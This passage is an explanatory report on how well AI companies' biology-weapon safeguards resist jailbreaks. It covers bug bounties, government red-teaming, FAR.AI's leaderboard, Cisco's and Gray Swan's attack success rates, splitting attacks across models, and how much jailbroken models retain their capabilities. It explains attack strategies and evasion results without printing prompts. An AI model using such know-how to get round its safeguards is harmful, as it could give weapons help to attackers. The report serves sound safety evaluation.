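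| Probe, then probe and exchange classifier together | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | None at half detail |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last design and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find. The four universal jailbreaks against the oldest design took an average of 27 hours to find, and the one against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours.

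For the third design, Anthropic reports only that no attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is a weaker result than the last design's, because an attack could fall short of full detail and still meet a threshold of half the detail. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the third design, but only with substantial effort and automated tools. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty therefore doesn't prove that none exists.

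The newest design has the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on a small number of findings. Participants found 14 such vulnerabilities in the oldest and newest designs combined, and 22% of the attempts were against the newest. If the two designs were equally strong, the newest would have about three of the 14 on average, and would have one or none about 15% of the time by chance. The real uncertainty is greater, because this calculation treats every attempt as independent, while one person may make thousands of related attempts.

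### Why the results do not form one trend

In three successive tests, testers found no universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours, one in about 3,700 hours and none in over 1,700 hours. Anthropic changed almost everything else between the tests besides its defences, so these results don't show that the defences slipped in February 2025 and then recovered.

Participants in the first bounty attacked the over-strict prototype, and those in the public challenge attacked classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. The four later designs had to cover all four kinds of weapon while refusing very few ordinary requests. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions for the last two designs, and it had already found in the first bounty that some questions were much harder than others.

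The programs also defined success differently. The first bounty required ten passing answers, and later ones required eight. In the public challenge, a grader decided whether an answer shared enough detail with an unprotected model's answer, and staff then judged whether the method was general enough.

The highest reward rose from $15,000 to between $25,000 and $35,000 in the later tests. For the last two designs, Anthropic also added a bonus for each answer that had at least 75% of the detail of an unprotected model's answer. It paid more for universal jailbreaks and less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. This gave participants more reason to look for the most dangerous flaws and less reason to report partial ones, which could explain some of the apparent fall in high-risk vulnerabilities. But Anthropic also gave participants in these tests sample questions and their grading criteria,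 which should have made attacks easier.

Even with identical rules, the numbers would be too small for a trend. Suppose universal jailbreaks turn up at the rate seen in the public challenge, one per 3,700 hours. The chance of finding none in 1,736 hours would be

e^(−1,736 ÷ 3,700) ≈ 63%

where e is about 2.718. A system no stronger than the one in the challenge would therefore pass the later test more often than not. The total hours also say little about any one attacker, because they include everyone who got nowhere.

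### OpenAI's bounties

OpenAI began its biology bounties in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) required a single prompt that got the agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) extended the offer to GPT-5 that September, and its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) lists $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten questions answered with several prompts.

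In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the $25,000 prize but cut the number of questions to five, which makes it easier for a jailbreak to count as universal. But OpenAI also requires the prompt to work in a new chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic's published criteria, by contrast, concern the answers the attacker obtained.

On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the bounty a permanent private programme, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. It did not report whether anyone had won the earlier prize, how many people had taken part or how long they had spent. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had succeeded and it wanted to attract better attackers, or because it had learned enough from successful attacks to want more of them. Participants can't disclose whether their attacks worked, because they sign a non-disclosure agreement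 that covers their prompts, the model's answers and all findings.

Anthropic has published the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of questions they got answered. An attacker would learn much less from these figures than from working jailbreaks, which it is sensible to keep secret. Without such figures, OpenAI's bounties may help the company repair its safeguards, but they give outsiders almost no evidence of how strong those safeguards are.

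### Working with government testers

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, began attacking OpenAI's biology safeguards in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a cycle in which the Institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the Institute attacked again.

The Institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to retrain its classifiers, while others exposed faults in the surrounding product, including ways for harmful material to pass unchecked. By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. OpenAI argues that an ordinary user who triggered that many flags would probably lose their account before finishing.

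These testers had advantages that a criminal would lack. OpenAI gave them its internal policy on biological misuse, versions of the model with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the system that monitored conversations. It also switched off account bans. An attack found under these conditions proves that a weakness exists, but an outsider might take much longer to find it or never find it at all.

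Anthropic gave similar access to the Institute and to its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both tested several versions of the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and could see the classifiers' scores during testing. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the government testers found several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic redesigned the system's architecture in response to one of them, because fixing that jailbreak alone would have left the system open to similar attacks.

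CAISI's best-documented work on attacks is about the hijacking of AI agents. In July 2025 its staff found a way to take control of ChatGPT agent's computer session. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* covers a public contest with more than 400 participants and 250,000 attempts to hijack AI agents through malicious instructions hidden in their data. Participants hijacked all 13 models at least once. These results don't measure how often biology safeguards fail, because hijacking harms the agent's user, whereas in a weapons jailbreak the user is the attacker.

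### A universal jailbreak in every system tested

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, draws on two years of tests. The Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those from a similarly capable model without safeguards.

Jailbreaks had become harder to find, at least for some models. The Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier one in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

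The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". The Institute does not name either system or say whether the same company made both, although the wording suggests a steady advance. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that month, Davies (2025), who works on the Institute's testing, gave times of about 30 minutes and five hours for recent models from different companies. Differences between developers could therefore explain part of the 40-fold gap.

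Protection also varied by subject. Breaking one model's safeguards took about five hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The Institute also found that protection can vary within a single category of misuse, with models answering some harmful requests without any jailbreak.

More capable models were not much better protected. The Institute compared models' scores on a difficult science test with how well they resisted attacks in a public contest. Differences in scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The Institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into their defences. The contest covered attacks on AI agents across many kinds of harm, so the figure is only indirect evidence about biology. CAISI likewise found no uniform link between capability and resistance to hijacking.

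### Results from 2026

The Institute reported in February 2026 that it had developed an automated attack effective against the best-defended systems.

Four months later, in June, Anthropic reported a better result for Claude Fable 5. The US government, the UK Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had spent a total of thousands of hours attacking its safeguards before launch, and Anthropic said none of them had yet found a universal jailbreak. That would make Fable 5 an exception to the Institute's record up to the end of 2025. However, this is Anthropic's own account, and it includes no separate result for biology. Anthropic also describes a universal jailbreak loosely, as a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly, without specifying a number of questions or a required level of detail.

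Because "jailbreak" is a loose term, people can disagree about whether a model has been broken. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic disputed an alleged jailbreak of Fable 5 within days of the model's launch. A person who gets one forbidden answer can reasonably call it a jailbreak, even if the company is also right to say that nobody has found a universal one.

The version of Fable 5 that was tested is also no longer in use. The US government imposed export controls on the model soon after its launch, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that it returned on 1 July with additional restrictions. Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier in August, so the attackers who tested Fable 5 before launch faced a stricter one.

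In May 2026, the Institute announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing. The UK government intended the Trends Report to become a regular publication, but the Institute had not posted a second edition by late October 2026. The Institute's published times are therefore for models released by October 2025, several generations before Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

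### What hours-to-break measures

The Institute's figure is the expert time needed to find a universal jailbreak that works at a high rate. It is easy to understand and reflects a real deterrent, since an attack that takes a specialist all day will put off more people than one that takes 10 minutes. But Davies calls it a "pretty rough metric", and it can mislead in several ways.

The time needed to break a model's safeguards depends on who is attacking and what they know. The Institute expects a novice to need far longer than its experts. Its testers also improve with practice, so a model that takes them five hours to break today may be better defended than one that took five hours a year ago. The 10-minute result relied on an already public weakness, so it reflected how well the developer had kept up with known attacks as much as how hard it was to break the system without one.

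One person may spend seven hours finding a jailbreak, but anyone who receives it can use it at once, until the developer notices and blocks it. A full measure of protection would therefore include how easily the jailbreak spreads and how quickly the developer responds. Account bans also matter, because an attack that takes seven hours with bans switched off may take weeks when the attacker has to keep opening new accounts.

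Automation makes the figure harder to interpret, because when software does most of the searching, the expert's time falls while the computing bill rises. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from FAR.AI, instead estimates the attacker's cost in dollars, which can cover both. The same number of hours or dollars is a bigger obstacle for some attackers than for others. Seven hours of specialist work may stop an isolated novice but would barely slow a state programme.

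The measure also doesn't capture how useful the answers are. In the 40-fold comparison, the Institute recorded how often each model complied with harmful requests, and it warns that compliance does not show whether the information was accurate or usable by a novice.

After Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft scale that separately rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily an attacker could obtain it. The number of hours needed to break a safeguard mostly affects the last rating. A jailbreak that took months to find would score low there but could score high on the other three. Anthropic wrote the scale for cyberattacks. A biological version would need a different way to judge real-world effort, because an attacker can test malicious software in minutes but has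 to test a biological procedure in a laboratory.

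## How robustness differs between companies

The times government testers recorded are a poor guide to which company has the strongest safeguards, because the testers' methods and the models changed between tests. A fair comparison needs the same attacks, questions and grading for every model, and it has to be done quickly because developers keep changing their safeguards. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation in Berkeley, California, ran such a test in the summer of 2026.

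### One set of attacks for every model

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June, then Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 in the week of 13 July. The tests used the companies' paid developer interfaces, so they covered each company's filters as well as its models.

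The researchers prepared 360 harmful goals (requests that a model should refuse), with 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half the goals were requests for technical details with little legitimate use, with no reason given. The rest openly stated a harmful aim. The researchers also had the newest model from each company rate every goal. Only one of these 1,440 ratings was "harmless", with blocked questions counted as harmful ratings. A model that helped with a goal was therefore almost always helping with something harmful by its own standard.

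The researchers collected 67 known attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, which software can combine in more than 100 million ways. They drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500. None of the attacks changed in response to the model's replies.

Running every attack on every goal would have cost too much, so the researchers tested in three rounds. They first tried each attack on eight goals per field. If it worked on at least half of the goals in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones in that field, and if it again worked on at least half, they tried it on all 72. They called an attack universal if it drew harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 goals (54 or more) in at least one field.

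| Model | Universal among 1,000 random attacks | Universal among 500 expert attacks | Plain biological requests blocked by a filter | Plain radiological and nuclear requests blocked by a filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 82% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 99% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 90% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The last two columns cover requests made without a jailbreak. They show how often a filter stopped the request before the model answered, averaged over the two kinds of goal.

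Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's attacks were universal, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. Both sets of attacks worked best on the same models in the same fields, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A developer can therefore use cheap random testing to find where a model is weak, though the results will understate how weak it is.

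### Biology held better than nuclear questions

In biology, random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models in the table. The expert found ten for Grok 4.3 but none for its successor, Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 was about as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 or more so, which suggests that SpaceXAI worked on its biology safeguards in particular.

For radiological and nuclear questions, however, both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had universal jailbreaks. The researchers also put each goal to each model ten times in plain words, without a jailbreak. Grok gave a harmful answer at least once for seven of the 72 radiological and nuclear goals, but for only one of the 72 biological ones. The other three models gave no harmful answers in either field.

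The filters help explain this difference. All four companies blocked most biological requests before the model answered, but only Anthropic did the same for radiological and nuclear requests. This fits most companies' frameworks, which give nuclear weapons lower priority. GPT-5.6 Sol still resisted radiological and nuclear jailbreaks, so OpenAI must have relied mainly on the model's own refusals or on checks of its answers.

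FAR.AI's combined category also covers radioactive sources and reactor accidents, so a universal jailbreak in that category doesn't prove that a model would help with a nuclear weapon.

### What the grader missed

GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, graded each answer on compliance with the request, relevance, and the share of expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass on all three.

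FAR.AI's staff checked the grader by labelling 600 answers themselves. Its labels matched theirs for 89% of them. It wrongly flagged 2.3% of the answers that staff labelled as failed jailbreaks, but missed 23.6% of those they labelled as successful. In biology, it missed 20 of 60 successful jailbreaks (33%) and raised no false alarms.

Those misses matter a great deal for the biology results. With no false alarms,

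measured success rate = true success rate × share of successes the grader catches

If the grader catches 67% of successes in biology, an attack that works every time will score about 67% on average, which is below the 75% threshold. In the radiological and nuclear field, where the grader caught 77%, an attack would have to work on about 97% of goals to reach the threshold. Passing the threshold was therefore considerably harder than succeeding on 75% of goals, and it was hardest in biology.

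The grader can't have missed a third of successes for every attack, since ten attacks passed in biology against Grok 4.3. Still, the lack of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that there may be more jailbreaks than they counted, but argue that the errors don't affect the ranking. A separate check supports them for the stronger companies. Staff read 200 randomly chosen answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and, after a second review, found no successful jailbreaks that the grader had missed.

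### The price of a jailbreak

FAR.AI also expresses robustness as a price. In its simplest form, this is the total spent on attacking a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found, which is the same as

cost per jailbreak = cost per try ÷ success rate

About one in 16 tries succeeded against Grok 4.5 (63 in 1,000), so FAR.AI's average of $58 per jailbreak works out to about $3.65 a try. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, about one in 56 succeeded (18 in 1,000), and the average of $278 works out to about $5 a try. Each try covered at least 40 questions, so each question cost at most 13 cents.

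However, an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and many of the 63 may be variations on the same idea. The researchers therefore also modelled an attacker who tests each jailbreak on eight questions, drops it if it fails on more than half, and runs the rest on about 100 questions to check that they are reliable. After a correction for near-duplicates, the estimated cost for radiological and nuclear help is $136 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. Without the eight-question check, it rises to $838 for Grok and about $2,800 for Gemini.

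The estimated cost of a jailbreak can change several-fold depending on the method used to calculate it. FAR.AI's launch announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 as the cost of a universal jailbreak for cyberattack help from Grok 4.5, while the corrected estimate in the full report is $206. All these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They are better for ranking models than for predicting what a criminal would spend, and the ranking stayed the same when the researchers varied their assumptions.

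Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no such average, because there were no successes to divide by. What the test provides is an upper limit on the success rate. If a share p of random attacks works, the chance that 1,000 in a row fail is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.3%

With 95% confidence, fewer than about three in 1,000 such attacks would work on either model, compared with 63 in 1,000 for Grok. FAR.AI converts this limit into a minimum cost of about $14,200. This minimum is the same for both models in all five fields because it depends on how much testing FAR.AI did. If FAR.AI had run twice as many attacks and all had failed, the minimum would have roughly doubled.

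This limit applies only to attacks drawn from the same pool. FAR.AI left out methods that adapt an attack to the model's replies. These methods cost more to run but can work better against strong defences. The automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute reported in February 2026 is one such method.

According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*, the US government restricted Fable 5 in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic addressed before the model returned. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 after that fix but before Anthropic narrowed the model's broad biology classifier in August.

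The broad classifier matters because FAR.AI measured only how models handled harmful requests. A company could get a perfect score by blocking every question about biology, and Anthropic came close to doing so with Fable 5 in July. To score well on the index that Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) announced on 1 December, a model has to refuse harmful requests and still help with harmless ones. Four of the index's five tests are public evaluations, and Artificial Analysis built the fifth to check whether models still refuse when common jailbreak techniques are used.

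### A minimum standard, and how companies responded

Alongside the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Version 1.0 requires that no known or easily discovered attack of the tested kinds reliably gets a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Developers can meet it using defences that their competitors have already publicly described and deployed. A model that fails the standard lacks state-of-the-art protection, though one that passes isn't necessarily secure.

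Timm and colleagues recommend several independent layers of safeguards, including filters on questions and answers and probes of the model's internal activity. They also suggest monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, because a harmful plan may be easier to recognise there than in a disguised answer. They attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on such layers, which Anthropic began deploying in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025. The UK Institute similarly believes that the effort put into safeguards explains robustness better than a model's ability does.

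Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results did not comprehensively assess Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. Shah added that the company uses several layers of protection and constantly improves them. An Anthropic spokesperson credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not answer a journalist's request for comment.

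Shah's point about severity is reasonable, because FAR.AI weights jailbreaks for cyberattacks and chemical weapons equally in its headline count, and the graders did not check whether the answers were correct. But severity doesn't explain why the same 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreaks for two of Google's competitors.

FAR.AI is not a complete outsider either, because it also tests models for developers before release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, mention this work in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* and complain that confidentiality agreements suppress public disclosure of the flaws researchers find. A public comparison like this one is valuable partly because so much other testing stays private.

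### Cisco's five turns and the 88% figure

Two days before FAR.AI launched its leaderboard, a news report seemed to contradict the leaderboard's favourable results for Claude and GPT. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal account of a demonstration by researchers at Cisco, the networking and security company, who got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation. According to the headline, attack success rates "hit 88%".

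The 88% comes from an earlier Cisco study that was not specifically about biology. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), published on 27 May, tested 15 closed models on many kinds of harm, including hate speech, profanity and specialised advice. The researchers sent each model 2,006 single prompts and ran 6,986 attacks across the 15 models in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies.

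| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34% | 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 11% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34% | 8% |

The five Claude models in the study had rates of 11% to 16% in conversations. Turning on reasoning cut Grok's rate from 88% to 43%, a larger difference than that between many of the other models. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did worse on single prompts than in conversations, so single-prompt scores don't reliably predict how a model will hold up against someone who keeps trying.

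These rates can't substitute for success rates on biology. Most combinations of model and subject had only about five conversational attacks, too few for a reliable rate, and the success rate across all models varied by subject, from 4% for bomb threats to 61% for murder. Cisco's staff also deliberately included difficult prompts. The study aimed to measure the models themselves rather than finished products with a company's content filters.

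Cisco has a commercial interest in the subject. Its presentation *Securing your AI installs using AI Defense* (2025) promotes the company's AI Defense product to businesses that build their own AI applications. This interest is a reason to look closely at what Cisco counted as a success, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

The results of the Cisco demonstration and FAR.AI's test can both be right because the two used different criteria for success. Cisco's researchers needed to get some restricted information from each chatbot. FAR.AI looked for a single method that worked on at least 54 of 72 goals.

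Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 25% chance of working on any one question, about the rate Cisco measured for GPT-5.4 in conversations. Someone who tries it on five questions has a good chance of at least one forbidden answer:

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

On FAR.AI's 72 goals, the same attack would succeed about 18 times, far short of 54. It would make a convincing demonstration of a broken safeguard and still add nothing to FAR.AI's count. (The calculation treats the questions as independent.)

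The studies also differed in that FAR.AI's attacks followed a fixed script, while Cisco's researchers could change their approach when a model resisted. A fixed script allows a fairer comparison between models, but an adaptive attacker better shows what a determined person could do. Cisco's study in May also covered older models than FAR.AI's final round in July.

Differences in grading may matter most. FAR.AI's grader required at least half of the harmful details expected in a full answer. Conley and Chang recorded only whether an attack had met its objective, and took those labels from Cisco's existing evaluation data without rechecking them. "Information about biological weapons" could mean anything from a textbook fact to a working procedure, so a success rate means little unless the testers explain what they counted as a success.

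The industry is trying to agree on a scale for jailbreak severity. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum in November, modelled on the severity scores that security teams give to software flaws. Its criteria resemble those of Anthropic's earlier draft scale for cyberattacks. With a shared scale, different tests could report results in the same terms, including a score for the severity that Shah's objection concerns.

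The tests roughly agree on the order of the companies. Both FAR.AI and Cisco found Grok and Gemini easier to break than Claude and the leading GPT models. In August, F5's *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* (2026) placed Claude Fable 5 at the top of its security ranking and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. F5 also sells security products, but FAR.AI doesn't, and the three used different tests, so their agreement is better evidence of the companies' relative strength than any single percentage.

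### Results for the newest models

FAR.AI's July results predate Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. The company Gray Swan has newer figures for two of these families. It runs public contests in which people try to break AI models, and uses the attacks they invent to test new releases. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards, using both single prompts and longer conversations:

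| Model | Date of report | Biological misuse | Chemical misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 17 November 2026 | 3.3% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | 6.2% | 5.7% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 34 attempts to break GPT-6.2 Astra's biology safeguards once, and about 16 to break Gemini 4 Neon's. This gap is much smaller than the one FAR.AI found between GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google may have improved its safeguards, but the gap could also be smaller because the method changed, since Gray Swan's test counts a single success as a break and doesn't require a universal jailbreak.

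All three models did slightly worse on biology than on chemistry, but in FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did better on biology than on any other field. The high miss rate of FAR.AI's grader in biology may partly explain this, though the two tests also used different questions and attacks.

Gray Swan's latest contest, from 16 to 27 November, drew 4,508 participants, and only 1,179 of them broke at least one model. Attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% of the time against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 38-fold difference between models available at the same time.

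### When a blocked user goes elsewhere

Someone refused by one chatbot can try another. An attacker who will accept help from any of the four main models in FAR.AI's test needs only the cheapest universal jailbreak, which costs $58. That price would stay the same even if Anthropic made its safeguards ten times harder to break.

FAR.AI's own researchers had to do something similar. They used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to write the harmful goals. The leading closed models often refused to judge the goals, so the researchers used three other models. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, had already found that attackers with little skill got past the DeepSeek model's safeguards in 98–100% of attempts in every field tested, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. One publicly available jailbreak, written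 for the model's predecessor, still worked unchanged.

An attacker can also divide the work between models. Suppose that two models each answer half of the questions in a field under attack, and that their failures are independent. Together they will answer

1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%

of the questions, enough to meet FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak even though neither model comes close to it alone. In practice, models tend to refuse many of the same questions, so the gain would be smaller. But tests that score each model separately can't detect this risk at all.

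Strong safeguards on one model are still worth having. If that model is also the most capable in biology, a blocked attacker has to settle for worse advice from another. The benefit shrinks as less protected models catch up. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard University, expects that if a major misuse incident happens in the near or medium term, it will almost certainly involve a system without state-of-the-art safeguards.

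Moving between models also takes time, and each company may notice the failed attempts. But a company sees only the attempts on its own models, so a person banned by one can start again at another with a clean record unless the first company warns the second. Anthropic gave such a warning when it found a platform passing refused biology questions to a competitor's model.

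## What a successful jailbreak gives an attacker

An attacker who gets past every safeguard obtains only text, which may be wrong, or may be correct but require skills and equipment the attacker lacks. Most jailbreak tests count forbidden answers, which is much easier than measuring how much those answers would help someone make a weapon. Developers need some estimate of how much they would help before they can argue that a model is safe enough to release.

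### Whether a jailbroken model still works properly

A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, because the model has to process the jailbreak as well as the question. Researchers call this drop in performance the "jailbreak tax". If the tax were always high, an attacker would have to choose between a model that refuses and one that makes mistakes the attacker can't detect.

Early evidence supported this hope. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes a trial with 24 people who had scientific or technical backgrounds but no experience in biology. They had two or three days to draft a plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a model with safeguards plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. The group using the model without safeguards scored significantly higher than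 the other two. The jailbreak group did no better than the internet group, even with an extra day. Anthropic cautioned that other jailbreaks might give different results.

In May 2026 its own researchers showed why. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tried 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards. The researchers used five sets of harmless multiple-choice science questions, mostly about biology, and compared each model's scores with and without a jailbreak:

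relative loss = (normal score − jailbroken score) ÷ normal score

A model that fell from 80% to 74% would have lost 7.5% of its original score. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five models, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%. The remaining performance matters more to an attacker than the loss, and a jailbroken Opus 4.6 still beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 working normally on all five sets.

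The jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that needed reasoning than on questions that needed recall. Averaged over the models, the loss was 21.8% on the question set with the heaviest reasoning and 12.0% on the set with the lightest. In a preliminary experiment with an agent task, in which a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training worked through many steps by itself, some of the jailbreaks cut performance by an average of 40%. A weapons project is more like a long task than a quiz, so the 7.7% may understate how much a jailbreak would reduce the model's performance for an attacker.

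However, these are averages, and an attacker needs only one good jailbreak. The strongest in the set was the automated attack that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February. The researchers tried it on 25 harmful biology questions with each of the three models that Anthropic's classifiers protected. Between 92% and 100% of the exchanges got past the classifier, depending on the model, and the attack reduced the models' ability by less than 5%. For Opus 4.6 at maximum effort, the reduction was 2%. Versions of the attack that evaded the classifier more easily did not reduce ability any further. Most of the other jailbreaks rarely got past the classifier.

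The test had only 25 questions, so a result of 23 out of 25 fits a true rate anywhere between about 74% and 99%. The researchers also counted an exchange as a success if the classifier did not block it, even though the model's answer may have been wrong. They measured ability on harmless questions and assumed that it carries over to harmful ones. The UK Institute's finding that jailbroken answers were almost as accurate as those of an unprotected model makes this assumption more plausible.

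Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers' safety cases should not rely on the assumption that jailbreaks make a model much less capable. Three months earlier, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had relied on that assumption to some extent, citing "limited testing" in which most jailbreaks seemed to degrade the model.

### What novices gain on paper

If the answers are good, the next step is to measure what people can do with them. Uplift trials usually do this by comparing a group that has a model with a group that has only the internet.

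The gains are large on written tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Accuracy rose from about 5% without a model to about 17% with one, roughly a 3.4-fold gain, though most answers were still wrong. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds.

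Novices with AI help outscored experts on three of the four question sets that had expert results. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. On many sets, the models scored higher alone than when novices used them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty getting past safeguards. They report this as participants having little difficulty, which is a stronger claim than their analysis supports. The test questions were proxies for dangerous ones, and many of the models dated from before Anthropic began using its classifiers.

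Participants with access to AI models also did better in two other trials. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible step-by-step laboratory instructions for a virology procedure, compared with people who had only the internet. In Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4, participants planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with an unprotected model and 25% without a model. This 2.53-fold uplift was just under the 2.8-fold threshold Anthropic had set for stronger safeguards.

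The margin of error on the 63% was 13 percentage points. Even if the 25% were exact, the uplift could be anywhere from 2.0x to 3.0x, so the trial could not show whether Opus 4 was above or below the threshold. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

### What they gain at the bench

From June to August 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience tried to learn virology techniques in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial shows roughly what a novice would gain if those classifiers failed completely.

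Participants had 39 four-hour sessions and no teacher. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a plain-language account by Active Site, which ran the trial, describes the three core tasks as keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus used in gene therapy. The graders did not know which group had produced each sample.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without access (6.6%). In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group. This difference fell just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended nearly every session.

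| Trial | Measure | Internet only | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Score for a written plan | 25% | 63% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Accuracy on computer-based problems | about 5% | about 17% |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |
| Hong and colleagues | All three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

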